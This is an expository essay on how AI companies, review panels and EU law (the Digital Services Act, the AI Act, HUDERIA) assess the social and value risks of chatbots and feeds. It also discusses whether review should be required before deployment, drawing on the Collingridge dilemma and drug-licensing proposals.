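At Anthropic, philosophers work on the model itself. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, leads the team that shapes the character of its chatbot, Claude. She told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that developers should at least teach models to be good the way they teach people. She is also the main author of Claude's "constitution", a long document about how Claude should behave and why. She told Lawfare that Anthropic uses the document in several ways during training, some meant only to make the model understand it.

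Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses value risks more directly than anything in Stanford's lists. It warns against undermining the "structures in society that foster good collective discourse" and asks Claude to help people think well by their own standards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of the section on this subject. The section accepts that people will depend on AI for information, as they depend on a doctor or an encyclopedia, but says their trust should be "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". This is close to O'Neill's idea of well-placed trust.

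The people who write Claude's constitution have more influence over the product than an outside panel would, because their text is used to train the model. They can affect millions of conversations without vetoing anything. But the constitution describes how Claude should behave and is not a test a model must pass before Anthropic releases it. A good description is no evidence that the model fits it, so outsiders would have to check that separately.

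Anthropic also asked outsiders for advice. The constitution names 17 external commenters, including a Catholic bishop, a priest and the philosopher Will MacAskill. The company also met privately with dozens of religious scholars over several months, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). It had them sign nondisclosure agreements and insisted that key parts of many conversations stay confidential. Companies have secrets to protect, but confidentiality on this scale makes it hard for outsiders to learn what the scholars objected to and whether Anthropic changed anything in response. The founders of Stanford's review panel also kept applicants' names confidential, but they published counts of the objections and what became of the projects.

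#### Studying the effects

Anthropic's social scientists mostly work in a different part of the company, the Anthropic Institute. The company launched it on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The institute employs economists, social scientists and engineers, and combines a team that tests the limits of AI systems with teams that study how the systems are used and how they affect the economy. Its research questions include whether misuse of AI could fracture social cohesion and which values AI systems express.

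These researchers have information that no university panel could get, such as records of how people use Claude. They could find out, for instance, how often users ask for help checking a claim. Anthropic says the institute's findings will inform how the whole company acts, and promises candid reports. The announcement doesn't mention any power to delay or stop a release. The institute's head, Jack Clark, co-founded the company, so the institute's findings should at least reach the people who decide on releases.

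#### Advising on a product

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces the company's panel of outside advisers, who are mostly researchers in psychology, psychiatry and human–computer interaction. They are there to advise the company and ask questions, and OpenAI says it remains responsible for its decisions. Some members helped it decide which parental controls to build first for ChatGPT and how to word the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress.

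In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. The council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get round the age check. In March OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely.

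The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, lists several reasons for the decision besides the council's advice. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out. The system for guessing users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. Some employees thought the project had nothing to do with the company's mission, and some investors saw little profit in it and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

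The council had no binding vote, and OpenAI went on planning the feature for about two months after council members objected. Their warning may have given more influence to employees and investors who were already uneasy. A better test of advisers' influence would be a product that investors want and the advisers oppose. The council's remit is also narrow. Its members are well qualified to judge whether a chatbot harms a lonely teenager, but they would need colleagues with other expertise to judge how it affects an election campaign.

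### Whether reviewers need technical training

Greene and colleagues disagree among themselves about ethics review. One identifies mostly with the "atomists", who want to keep facts and values apart, one with the "holists", who think that is impossible, and one with neither. They report cases, some from their own experience, in which ethics reviewers misunderstood a paper. For example, reviewers might reject a paper on a method for explaining what a language model does because the explanations reveal that the model is biased. But the bias belongs to the model, and finding it shows that the method works, so rejecting the paper would suppress a tool for detecting the harm that worries the reviewers.

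They suggest that reviewers from the humanities and the "softer" social sciences should earn accreditation, for instance through an internship in industry or in a computer science department. Reviewers do need some technical knowledge. Nobody can judge whether a feed rewards insults without knowing that it ranks posts by predicted engagement. But an internship is a lot to ask of a historian who reviews four proposals a year, and a reviewer who trained at a company might find it awkward to criticize that company's products.

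Stanford pairs reviewers so that one of the two knows the field, and it lets applicants respond to the panel. One panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers explained that being close to an ice sheet did not affect some communities' sea level more than others'. The panel dropped the matter, and the researcher who described the exchange remembered it fondly. The team had to give only one reply, but if a conference had rejected its paper on the same grounds, it could have lost a publication. Reviewers therefore need more technical knowledge when their decisions are final.

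Computer scientists also have gaps in their training. For nearly all the researchers interviewed at Stanford, this was the only structured ethics review they had been through. When asked what research ethics involved, only three mentioned anything beyond what an IRB covers, and none of the three was an engineer. The case for sending engineers to a newsroom or a school is as strong as the case for giving historians an internship in a laboratory.

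Panels of professors also leave out the people whom a system affects. Bernstein and colleagues call this an obvious limitation of their own process. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, goes further in *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026). He warns against anointing certain experts or panels as judges of AI, and wants the public to be able to report problems the way programmers report bugs. Public reports would be a good way to learn of harms that no expert had imagined, but they suit systems already in use and would probably miss harm that builds up slowly.

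### How far reviewers agree

If a different pair of reviewers would have reached a different decision, an applicant's fate depends partly on luck. Bernstein and colleagues report very high agreement between two of the paper's authors, who independently sorted the same texts into themes such as privacy and misuse. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.96, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they were classifying comments that had already been written, this figure does not show that two panels would make the same comments.

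The founders think panels would probably show similar levels of concern about a given proposal, but they have not tested this. Panel members did disagree, and at least one wanted to veto several projects, but the panel ended up supporting them all. Sociologists tend to regard a badly designed study as an ethical problem, because wrong conclusions can mislead policymakers and damage trust in the field, whereas others see only a scientific weakness.

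Scientific reviewers also disagree a good deal. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about 23% of them. Ethical questions may well divide reviewers more. Greene and colleagues note that even experts in ethics often fail to reach a consensus.

Stanford picks reviewers from different fields in the hope that they will notice different risks, so disagreement about which risks to list is not necessarily a fault. The score for concern should be more consistent, because it helps determine which teams have to reply. To measure its reliability, the organizers could give the same twenty proposals to two panels and compare which ones each panel sends back.

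### How well social scientists forecast change

Panels also have to judge which possible harms are likely, and this partly requires forecasting social change. Social scientists seem suited to this, and Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested their forecasts in two tournaments, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In the first, 86 teams received past data on US trends such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias, and predicted the monthly figures for the following year. In the second, 120 teams made forecasts six months later with newer data.

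On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a figure would stay near its past average. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. The more accurate teams tended to have expertise in the subject, combine several disciplines and use simple models based on past data.

The result gives some support to mixed panels, but the comparison between teams was not randomized, and better forecasters may be more willing to work with other disciplines. The tournaments also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when prediction was unusually hard. They tested forecasts of general trends, whereas a panel needs to know what difference one project would make. That may be easier in some cases, since an experiment can measure the effect of changing a feed even when nobody can predict how polarized the country will be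 next year. Simple models based on past data were one of the few things that helped in the tournaments, but a new kind of system has no such data.

Reviewers can identify a risk more reliably than they can estimate its size. For example, reviewers who understand schools and the goal of an AI tutor can point out that it could neglect the pupils most likely to drop out, and the applicants can respond by changing the design. A claim that the tutor will increase the dropout rate by two points is a forecast, and a panel that needs such a number would do better to ask for a small trial.

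## Risk reports required by law

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) obliges the companies behind the largest online services in the EU to assess each year the risks their services pose to society, including risks to public debate, and to publish the results. By contrast, Stanford's panel has power only over researchers who want a grant, and OpenAI's advisers have no vote.

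### What the Digital Services Act requires

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them one by one. Under Article 34, each company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design of its service, from the way it functions and from what people do with it. The Act doesn't define a systemic risk, but every assessment has to cover four groups, which DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* summarizes:

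- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical or mental well-being

Trust and fact-finding are not on the list. A company could still cover them under civic discourse, which the Act does not define, or under freedom of information and media pluralism, which are among the fundamental rights it names.

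Companies have to consider foreseeable harm as well as past harm, and examine how their own feed algorithms, moderation and advertising contribute to it. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that they must also examine deliberate manipulation, such as networks of bots, and differences between regions and languages. An assessment that covered languages would have shown that Facebook had only one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014.

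Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. They must also consider how these measures affect people's rights, since removing too many posts harms debate too.

A company must make its first risk assessment by the date its duties begin, and repeat it at least once a year. It must also pay an outside auditor to check each year whether it has met its obligations. It has to publish the assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the auditor's report, but may leave out confidential material. The first companies assessed their risks in the summer of 2023, but the public could not read the results until November 2024.

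A company must also assess the risks before it launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on them. The company initially decides whether a feature meets that standard. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks first, and within four months TikTok had promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently.

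The clause did not prevent a much worse launch by X, whose users could ask its chatbot, Grok, in late 2025 and early 2026 to undress people in photographs. X could have foreseen this use by asking what people might do with a free image editor attached to a social network. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more and argues that the Act's risk framework should have helped to prevent the scandal. The Commission began investigating X's assessment and mitigation of the risks in January 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

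### How companies rate a risk

Most companies rate each risk twice. They first estimate how severe and how probable the harm would be without safeguards, which is the *inherent* risk. They then account for their safeguards to estimate the *residual* risk.

The owner of the imaginary feed that rewards insults might rate the damage to debate as 4 out of 5 for severity and 3 out of 4 for probability, and call the inherent risk high. It might then lower the rating because it reminds users to be polite, and report a medium residual risk. That rating depends on how well the reminders work, but someone reading the published assessment may see only "medium".

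*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a paper from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, compares the methods that social media companies used in the first two rounds. Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five. Google used no scale. A "medium" rating from one company therefore can't be compared with the same rating from another.

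The ratings can be hard to interpret even within one company. Before safeguards, Facebook put child abuse images at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2. After safeguards, all three were at tier 2. Taken literally, these ratings mean that child abuse images are now no greater a risk on Facebook than intellectual property infringement. Facebook may have good reasons for the ratings, but outsiders would need the figures behind the tiers to judge.

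### What outside readers found

Two advocacy groups graded the reports that companies published in November 2025, the second set to become public. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026), in *From First to Second Iteration*, looked only at civic discourse and elections. They used four benchmarks:

- *Design.* Does the company examine its own ranking, its pursuit of engagement and its payments to creators as possible sources of harm?
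- *Breadth.* Does it consider minority voices, self-censorship and lawful but damaging content all year round, or mainly disinformation at elections?
- *Measurement.* Does it publish a starting figure and a result for each safeguard, and explain why it chose that safeguard over others?
- *Governance.* Does it show who made the assessment, with what resources, and what changed because of outsiders' advice?

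The groups gave each company a mark from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong) on each benchmark.

| Company | Design | Breadth | Measurement | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LinkedIn | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| TikTok | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Their main finding was that companies blame "bad actors", such as foreign governments and people who run fake accounts, and seldom examine their own design. The companies mostly treat ranking as a neutral tool that others might misuse. LinkedIn asked whether its design could make harm worse, but largely concluded that being a professional network protected it. TikTok acknowledged that posts can spread very fast, but disclosed no negative findings and no study of the problem.

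A company that looked only for bad actors would miss harm that no bad actor causes, such as the harm from a feed that gives insulting posts more reach.

The marks are rough. Both groups campaign for stronger protection of democracy online and had criticized the first set of reports on similar grounds. They derived their benchmarks from Articles 34 and 35, but the Act doesn't mention some of what they wanted, such as "exposure diversity" figures. They also don't mention a second team grading the reports independently. Their complaint that companies leave out starting figures and results is stronger evidence than the marks, because anyone can check it by reading the reports.

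The marks also don't measure how safe a service is. X's marks total 10 out of 20, level with Google and LinkedIn and ahead of TikTok and Meta, partly because X wrote more openly about self-censorship. Yet ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* reports that X had no moderator for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an advocacy group, reviewed how three rounds of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, from 2023 to 2025, covered fundamental rights. The later reports were better organized, and all the platforms except YouTube had added a section on these rights. But ECNL found no meaningful improvement in the content, although each report was more than 100 pages long. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without showing which rights were most affected or how it had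 reached that rating.

ECNL's best examples are of numbers that don't support the claims based on them. X reported that users appealed against about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels and won 1% of those appeals, and concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. Out of 10,000 labelled posts, that would be 200 appeals and two reversals. The figure doesn't measure how many of the other 9,800 labels were wrong, because nobody appealed against them, and X decided the 200 appeals itself.

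ECNL also contrasts TikTok's claim that its automated moderation is over 98% accurate with the 43% of appealed decisions that TikTok reversed in the first half of 2025. Both figures could be right, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If TikTok had made 65 million decisions and got 2% wrong, it would have made 1.3 million errors, which is about the number of decisions it reversed. But ECNL is right that a serious assessment would have explained the difference.

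#### The regulators' overview

The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. Its first overview listed what companies and civil society groups had reported. The Board said it was neither giving guidance nor judging whether anyone had complied.

Watolla objects that the Board listed safeguards without asking whether they work, and did not compare how common each risk was across services or countries. Both criticisms are fair, since the Act requires an account of the most prominent risks as well as best practices. Watolla's further objection that the Board covers only harm that has already occurred fails, because the sentence quoted as evidence comes close to saying the opposite, that the Board gives no overview of risks that "would have materialised".

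Liberties and the Partnership add that the Board adopted the companies' habit of blaming bad actors. They fear that the Board's caution will lead companies to think small procedural improvements are enough.

### The companies' side

In its 2024 report, which Watolla quotes, X argued for looking at bad actors. It said that many risks on X are extensions of offline risks, that the same people misuse several platforms, and that they may stay ahead of its controls. This argument has some merit, since Myanmar's army ran a secret network of hate pages and the Act requires companies to look for manipulation. The evidence that platform design causes harm is also less clear than critics sometimes suggest, because experiments on feeds have found effects that are small or depend on exactly what researchers changed.

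Companies also have reasons to leave some details out of the published reports. For example, a spammer who knows the exact threshold at which software flags an account can stay just below it. The critics read the published versions, so the Commission may have seen evidence that they have not.

These arguments don't justify the lack of results. Twitter tested how its algorithm affected the time people spent on the platform, and Meta has altered feeds for tens of thousands of users at once. A company that can do this could also test whether a safeguard reduces hostility and publish the size of the effect without helping spammers.

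The newest reports, some of which companies have yet to publish, show that auditors sometimes disagree with the company that pays them. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that the pornography site Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that people would move to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

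Scott and Jahangir also found that companies now discuss generative AI throughout their reports, whereas a year earlier most called it an emerging threat. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but even after the Grok scandal it mostly discussed images made elsewhere and then posted on X, rather than the risk from its own product.

### What the Commission has acted on

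The Commission does not accept every risk assessment companies file. In 2026 it took several decisions at least partly because a company's assessment was poor.

| Date | Company | Fault in the assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Temu | Underestimated how often shoppers meet illegal products | €200 million fine |
| 20 July | AliExpress | Did not diligently assess the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods | €550 million fine |
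| 6 November | TikTok | Did not adequately assess how its feed repeats harmful content | Preliminary finding |
| 3 December | Meta | Did not adequately assess scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

Testing the products sold on a platform can expose an inadequate risk assessment, as it did in the Temu case. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the online marketplace had relied on general information about its industry and had not properly assessed how its recommendations and its affiliated influencers could spread illegal goods. An outside organization bought products on Temu for the Commission and tested them. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu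 to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promised an analysis of its own platform and "reliable metrics" for its safeguards.

The European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said that it invests substantial resources in assessing risks (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026).

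The preliminary finding against TikTok comes closest to the risks of a political feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. The case concerns mental health, but an algorithm can repeat angry political videos in the same way. The Commission treats the design itself as the source of the risk, and Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects consequences for other large platforms with similar feeds. TikTok can still contest the finding. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when the Commission criticized TikTok's "addictive design" in February, the company called the description "categorically false".

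The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that this risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports.

No company has yet paid a fine over civic discourse. Besides the Temu fine, the only fine under the Digital Services Act so far was €120 million against X in December 2025, for transparency failures (Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). The Commission has opened cases against X, Meta and TikTok over elections and civic discourse, but in January 2026 it was still investigating TikTok's role in Romania's 2024 election. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called this slowness "a danger to democracy", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s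 interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

The law defines what makes a charger safe, and a laboratory can show in an afternoon that one is unsafe. To show that a feed had damaged civic discourse, the European Commission would first have to say what healthy debate requires, and critics worry that such judgements invite political pressure. The Commission has moved cautiously in that direction with guidelines. *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, from November 2026, proposes measures to make feed algorithms safer around elections and to deal with newer AI.

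### Researchers' access to data

Outsiders could test the companies' claims if they had the data. Quaritsch describes the risk framework as a collaboration in which researchers and civil society add to the companies' self-assessments, so it works only if companies are transparent.

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. They can ask a platform for data that anyone could see on its site, such as public posts and the number of views. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, and explain which systemic risk they want to study. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to apply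 for internal data since October 2025.

The Commission's detailed rules mention records of what individual users saw and the results of platforms' own A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different users. These results could be very valuable because Article 40 gives outsiders no right to change a feed for an experiment, and a company may already have run the experiment they need.

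ECNL doubts that data access will make up for thin reports. Few civil society groups can analyse such data, many lack the resources and experience to apply for it, and some platforms obstruct or refuse requests. X, for example, has refused requests related to elections. ECNL therefore wants companies to publish their evidence without being asked.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with these duties. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold for designation, and OpenAI must now assess its risks, have it audited and give researchers access (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for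 OpenAI and the EU*).

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the search engine designation covers retrieving information but not conversation. If ChatGPT searches the web and gives a voter the wrong polling date, the error clearly belongs in OpenAI's risk assessment. If it spends 15 minutes persuading her to support a higher pension age without searching for anything, the assessment may not have to cover errors or influence in that conversation. That would exclude much of what persuasion experiments study. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to stay open until the Commission begins supervising the service. Outsiders may have to wait more than a year to read OpenAI's first assessment, because companies publish their assessments only after an audit.

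### What counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first consists of products, or safety parts of products, that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The second consists of systems for particular uses in eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment, policing, and justice and democratic processes.

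Besides systems intended to influence votes, the list includes systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and the law. Feeds that rank posts for engagement are intended for neither purpose, so the list does not cover them. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the feed algorithms of the largest social media platforms to the list, but negotiators dropped them from the final law.

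A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is also not high-risk, even if millions of people ask it whom to vote for. If a campaign turned the same chatbot into an automated canvasser, the canvasser would be high-risk. A court's AI research assistant and a newsroom's AI fact-checking assistant can both spread an invented source, but only the court's assistant can be high-risk.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for these models lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks to examine. This could cover someone deliberately using a chatbot to mislead voters, but it fits poorly with harm that nobody intends, such as people gradually losing the habit of checking claims.

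### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Digital Services Act instead places its assessment duty on the company that runs the service. Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private organizations that provide public services, for nearly all the uses listed in Annex III. Banks and insurers must also assess AI systems they use to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance.

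A court that wanted an AI research assistant would have to describe:

- the work in which judges and clerks would use it
- how long and how often they would use it
- who could be affected, such as defendants without a lawyer
- the specific harm those people could suffer, such as losing a case because of an invented precedent
- how people would oversee the system
- what the court would do if something went wrong, including how to complain

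The court would send the results of its assessment to the authority that supervises AI systems. The court could reuse an earlier assessment of a similar system, but would have to update it when circumstances changed.

This exercise would be useful to the court, but it starts from the people affected by one organization's use of a system. If every court in Europe relied on the same assistant, judges might gradually lose the skill of finding precedents, and a single court's assessment would probably not reveal the loss.

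The duty also generally leaves out automated canvassing, the most obvious threat to elections. A political party or consultancy that runs an automated canvasser is usually neither a public body nor a provider of public services, so it would not have to make this assessment, even though its system is high-risk under the law. The company that supplies the canvasser would still have to manage risks to fundamental rights.

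Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU amended the Act and postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. There are therefore no compulsory assessments to study yet, and nobody knows whether they will be better than the platforms' reports.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA that is better suited to assessing risks to values. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 to help governments and companies assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

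Assessors first study the system and the setting in which people will use it, and decide whether it needs a full assessment. They identify the people it could affect and consult them. They judge the severity, reach, reversibility and probability of each possible harm, much as BSR did in Myanmar. Finally, they plan how to prevent or repair the harm, and revisit the assessment as the system changes.

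Democracy is one of HUDERIA's subjects, so an assessor can ask how a feed affects public argument without first finding a person whose rights it violates. But HUDERIA is guidance, so nobody has to use it or publish the result. There is also no public collection of completed assessments of feeds or chatbots that outsiders could grade as they have graded the platforms' reports.

### Whose expertise the law requires

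None of these instruments requires an assessor to employ or consult a social scientist, a philosopher or a historian.

Under Recital 90 of the Digital Services Act, companies should rely on the best scientific insights and, where appropriate, involve independent experts and affected groups. A recital explains a law but doesn't impose a duty by itself. ECNL found that companies did little to follow this guidance. X mostly consulted governments and police, Facebook named topics such as women's safety without reporting what anyone had told it, and TikTok mentioned attending a human rights conference but not what it learned there. The Act is more specific about auditors, who must have expertise in risk management and technical competence. A firm of accountants and engineers could meet that standard without employing anyone who studies public debate.

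Under the AI Act's recitals, organizations "could" involve independent experts and representatives of affected groups in an Article 27 assessment. HUDERIA is firmer about consultation and treats AI as part of a sociotechnical system, but it is non-binding guidance. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives social scientists a legal route to platforms' data, but no role in writing the companies' assessments.

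The text of the law does not create a demand for social science, but enforcement could. The law requires safeguards to be effective, and the Commission has already obtained a promise of reliable metrics from Temu. If the Commission asked the same of a social media company, the company would need people who can measure hostility, self-censorship and misplaced trust. The company could still decide what good public debate is without consulting philosophers or people in the countries concerned.

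## Whether assessment should be required before deployment

Most of the EU's duties apply to services that millions of people already use. Lawmakers could instead require companies to complete a *pre-deployment assessment* before they release a system or feature. Whether this would help depends partly on a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980.

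While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the effects, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is the *Collingridge dilemma*. In the first month of the imaginary feed that rewards insults, its engineers could change the ranking in an afternoon. Five years later, advertisers have planned campaigns around the ranking and politicians have learned to write for it, so both have reasons to resist a change.

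Value risks make the dilemma worse, because a technology can change the values people use to judge it. An assessor who waits for good evidence may find that people's standards have changed. For example, people who get used to chatbots that cite no sources may stop seeing this as a fault. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2018) looked for a middle way between guessing early and waiting by studying online discussions of Google Glass, in which people were already giving privacy new meanings.

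Collingridge thought control was possible, but Genus and Stirling point out that many people cite his dilemma without engaging with his remedies. He advised keeping several options open, preferring technologies whose faults people can find quickly and correct cheaply, and avoiding decisions that can't be made in small steps. A platform could follow this advice by keeping a chronological feed as an option, so that users can leave the ranked feed and auditors can compare the two.

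Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against about forty years of mostly environmental and safety regulation. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean up the exhaust, but regulation did catch up. It worked best where technologies caused harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. Control was harder where the harm depended on how people responded to a technology, as with smartphones and social media, and where the technology was hard to define, as with AI. Most value risks have both features. Parson adds that catching up counts as success only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible.

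### The case for making review compulsory

Some damage remains after its cause is removed. On X, switching the algorithm on shifted people's political priorities, but switching it off did not shift them back. Withdrawing a product can also cause harm. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT. According to Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, this distressed many users who had come to depend on the chatbots. A regulator that acts late may have to choose between leaving a harmful product in use and hurting the people who rely on it.

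The evidence for this distress is thin, since both news reports cited are about Replika. The finding from X is stronger, though not conclusive. Both examples are good reasons to look for harm before millions of people use a product. A company could do that with a small trial, without asking anyone's permission, but it has little reason to run a trial that might produce evidence against its own product.

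Voluntary review is weak because the companies most likely to do harm can decline it. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (Meyers West and Kak, 2024) argues that fines don't solve the problem either, since rich technology companies plan for them as a yearly expense. A drug company, by contrast, earns nothing from a new medicine until a regulator approves it. European experience partly supports the argument about fines. Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms remained a risk despite the threat of fines, but Temu promised better measurement after the European Commission fined it.

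Supporters also argue that many people exposed to AI's risks never agreed to them. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society said that power determines how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. David Bates of Harvard noted that hospitals can tell patients about AI in their care, but patients cannot opt out. The lack of consent is even clearer in public discourse, since someone who has never opened X is still governed by politicians who read it.

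A review panel can't consent on the public's behalf, however, and newspapers don't need the public's permission to launch. The argument supports giving elected legislatures a say in which risks are acceptable, but it doesn't show that they should require approval for every product. Public opinion offers modest support for approval. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* cites a January 2022 poll, taken before ChatGPT was released, in which a slim majority of Americans (52%) wanted a regulator to pre-approve certain AI systems.

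### How a licence would work

Malgieri and Pasquale propose treating a high-risk AI system as unlawful until its provider has justified it. The provider would write a statement showing that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, non-manipulative, correctable and appropriate to its purpose. A public authority would evaluate the statement and decide whether to allow the system on the market. The provider would publish the statement or a summary, which the authority could use to reconsider the risks from time to time.

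The authority would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people. It might later extend lighter duties to smaller firms. Licence fees would help pay for staff.

Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, a company selling an automated canvasser would have to prove before an election that the canvasser's claims were accurate and its methods fair. The company could submit persuasion experiments and fact-checks of the canvasser's conversations as evidence. But Malgieri and Pasquale take their definition of "high-risk" from the draft AI Act, so the proposal would probably not cover a feed that ranks posts for engagement, however many people it affected.

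They expect free-speech objections and compare a licence to the permit a city requires for a parade. The comparison works for rules that ignore what the marchers want to say. They cite an Illinois court that applied a relatively lenient test to a facial recognition law because the law did not depend on content. A licence that depended on whether a feed was good for political debate would be much harder to defend this way, because the authority would have to judge what people were saying to each other.

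#### Why drug approval is a poor model

Many proposals take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that the agency's power comes from being able to both require tests and veto drugs. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator because its future profits depend on getting more drugs approved.

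This arrangement relies on conditions that drugs largely meet. The last column of the table applies those conditions to feeds and chatbots.

| What the regulator needs | Drugs | Feeds and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A product it can identify | A particular molecule | A ranking or model that the company may change at any time |
| Firms it can identify | A manageable number, which want patents | A few large platforms, but anyone can adapt an openly available model |
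| Tests for known harms | Established measures of liver damage and other side effects | Usable measures of persuasion and hostility, poor ones for lost habits of checking |
| A view of the testing | Registered trials | Private experiments inside companies |
| A view of the release | Doctors and insurers notice unapproved drugs | Users may not notice a changed ranking |

A law could meet some of these conditions by making companies register their experiments and report changes to the ranking. The lack of good tests is a deeper problem. Drug regulators know that liver damage is harmful and where to look for it, but a regulator of feeds would first have to define harm. The harm can also spread to people who never used the product, and a trial that studied only users, as a drug trial studies only patients, would miss it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, but they expect regulators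 to need better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation first.

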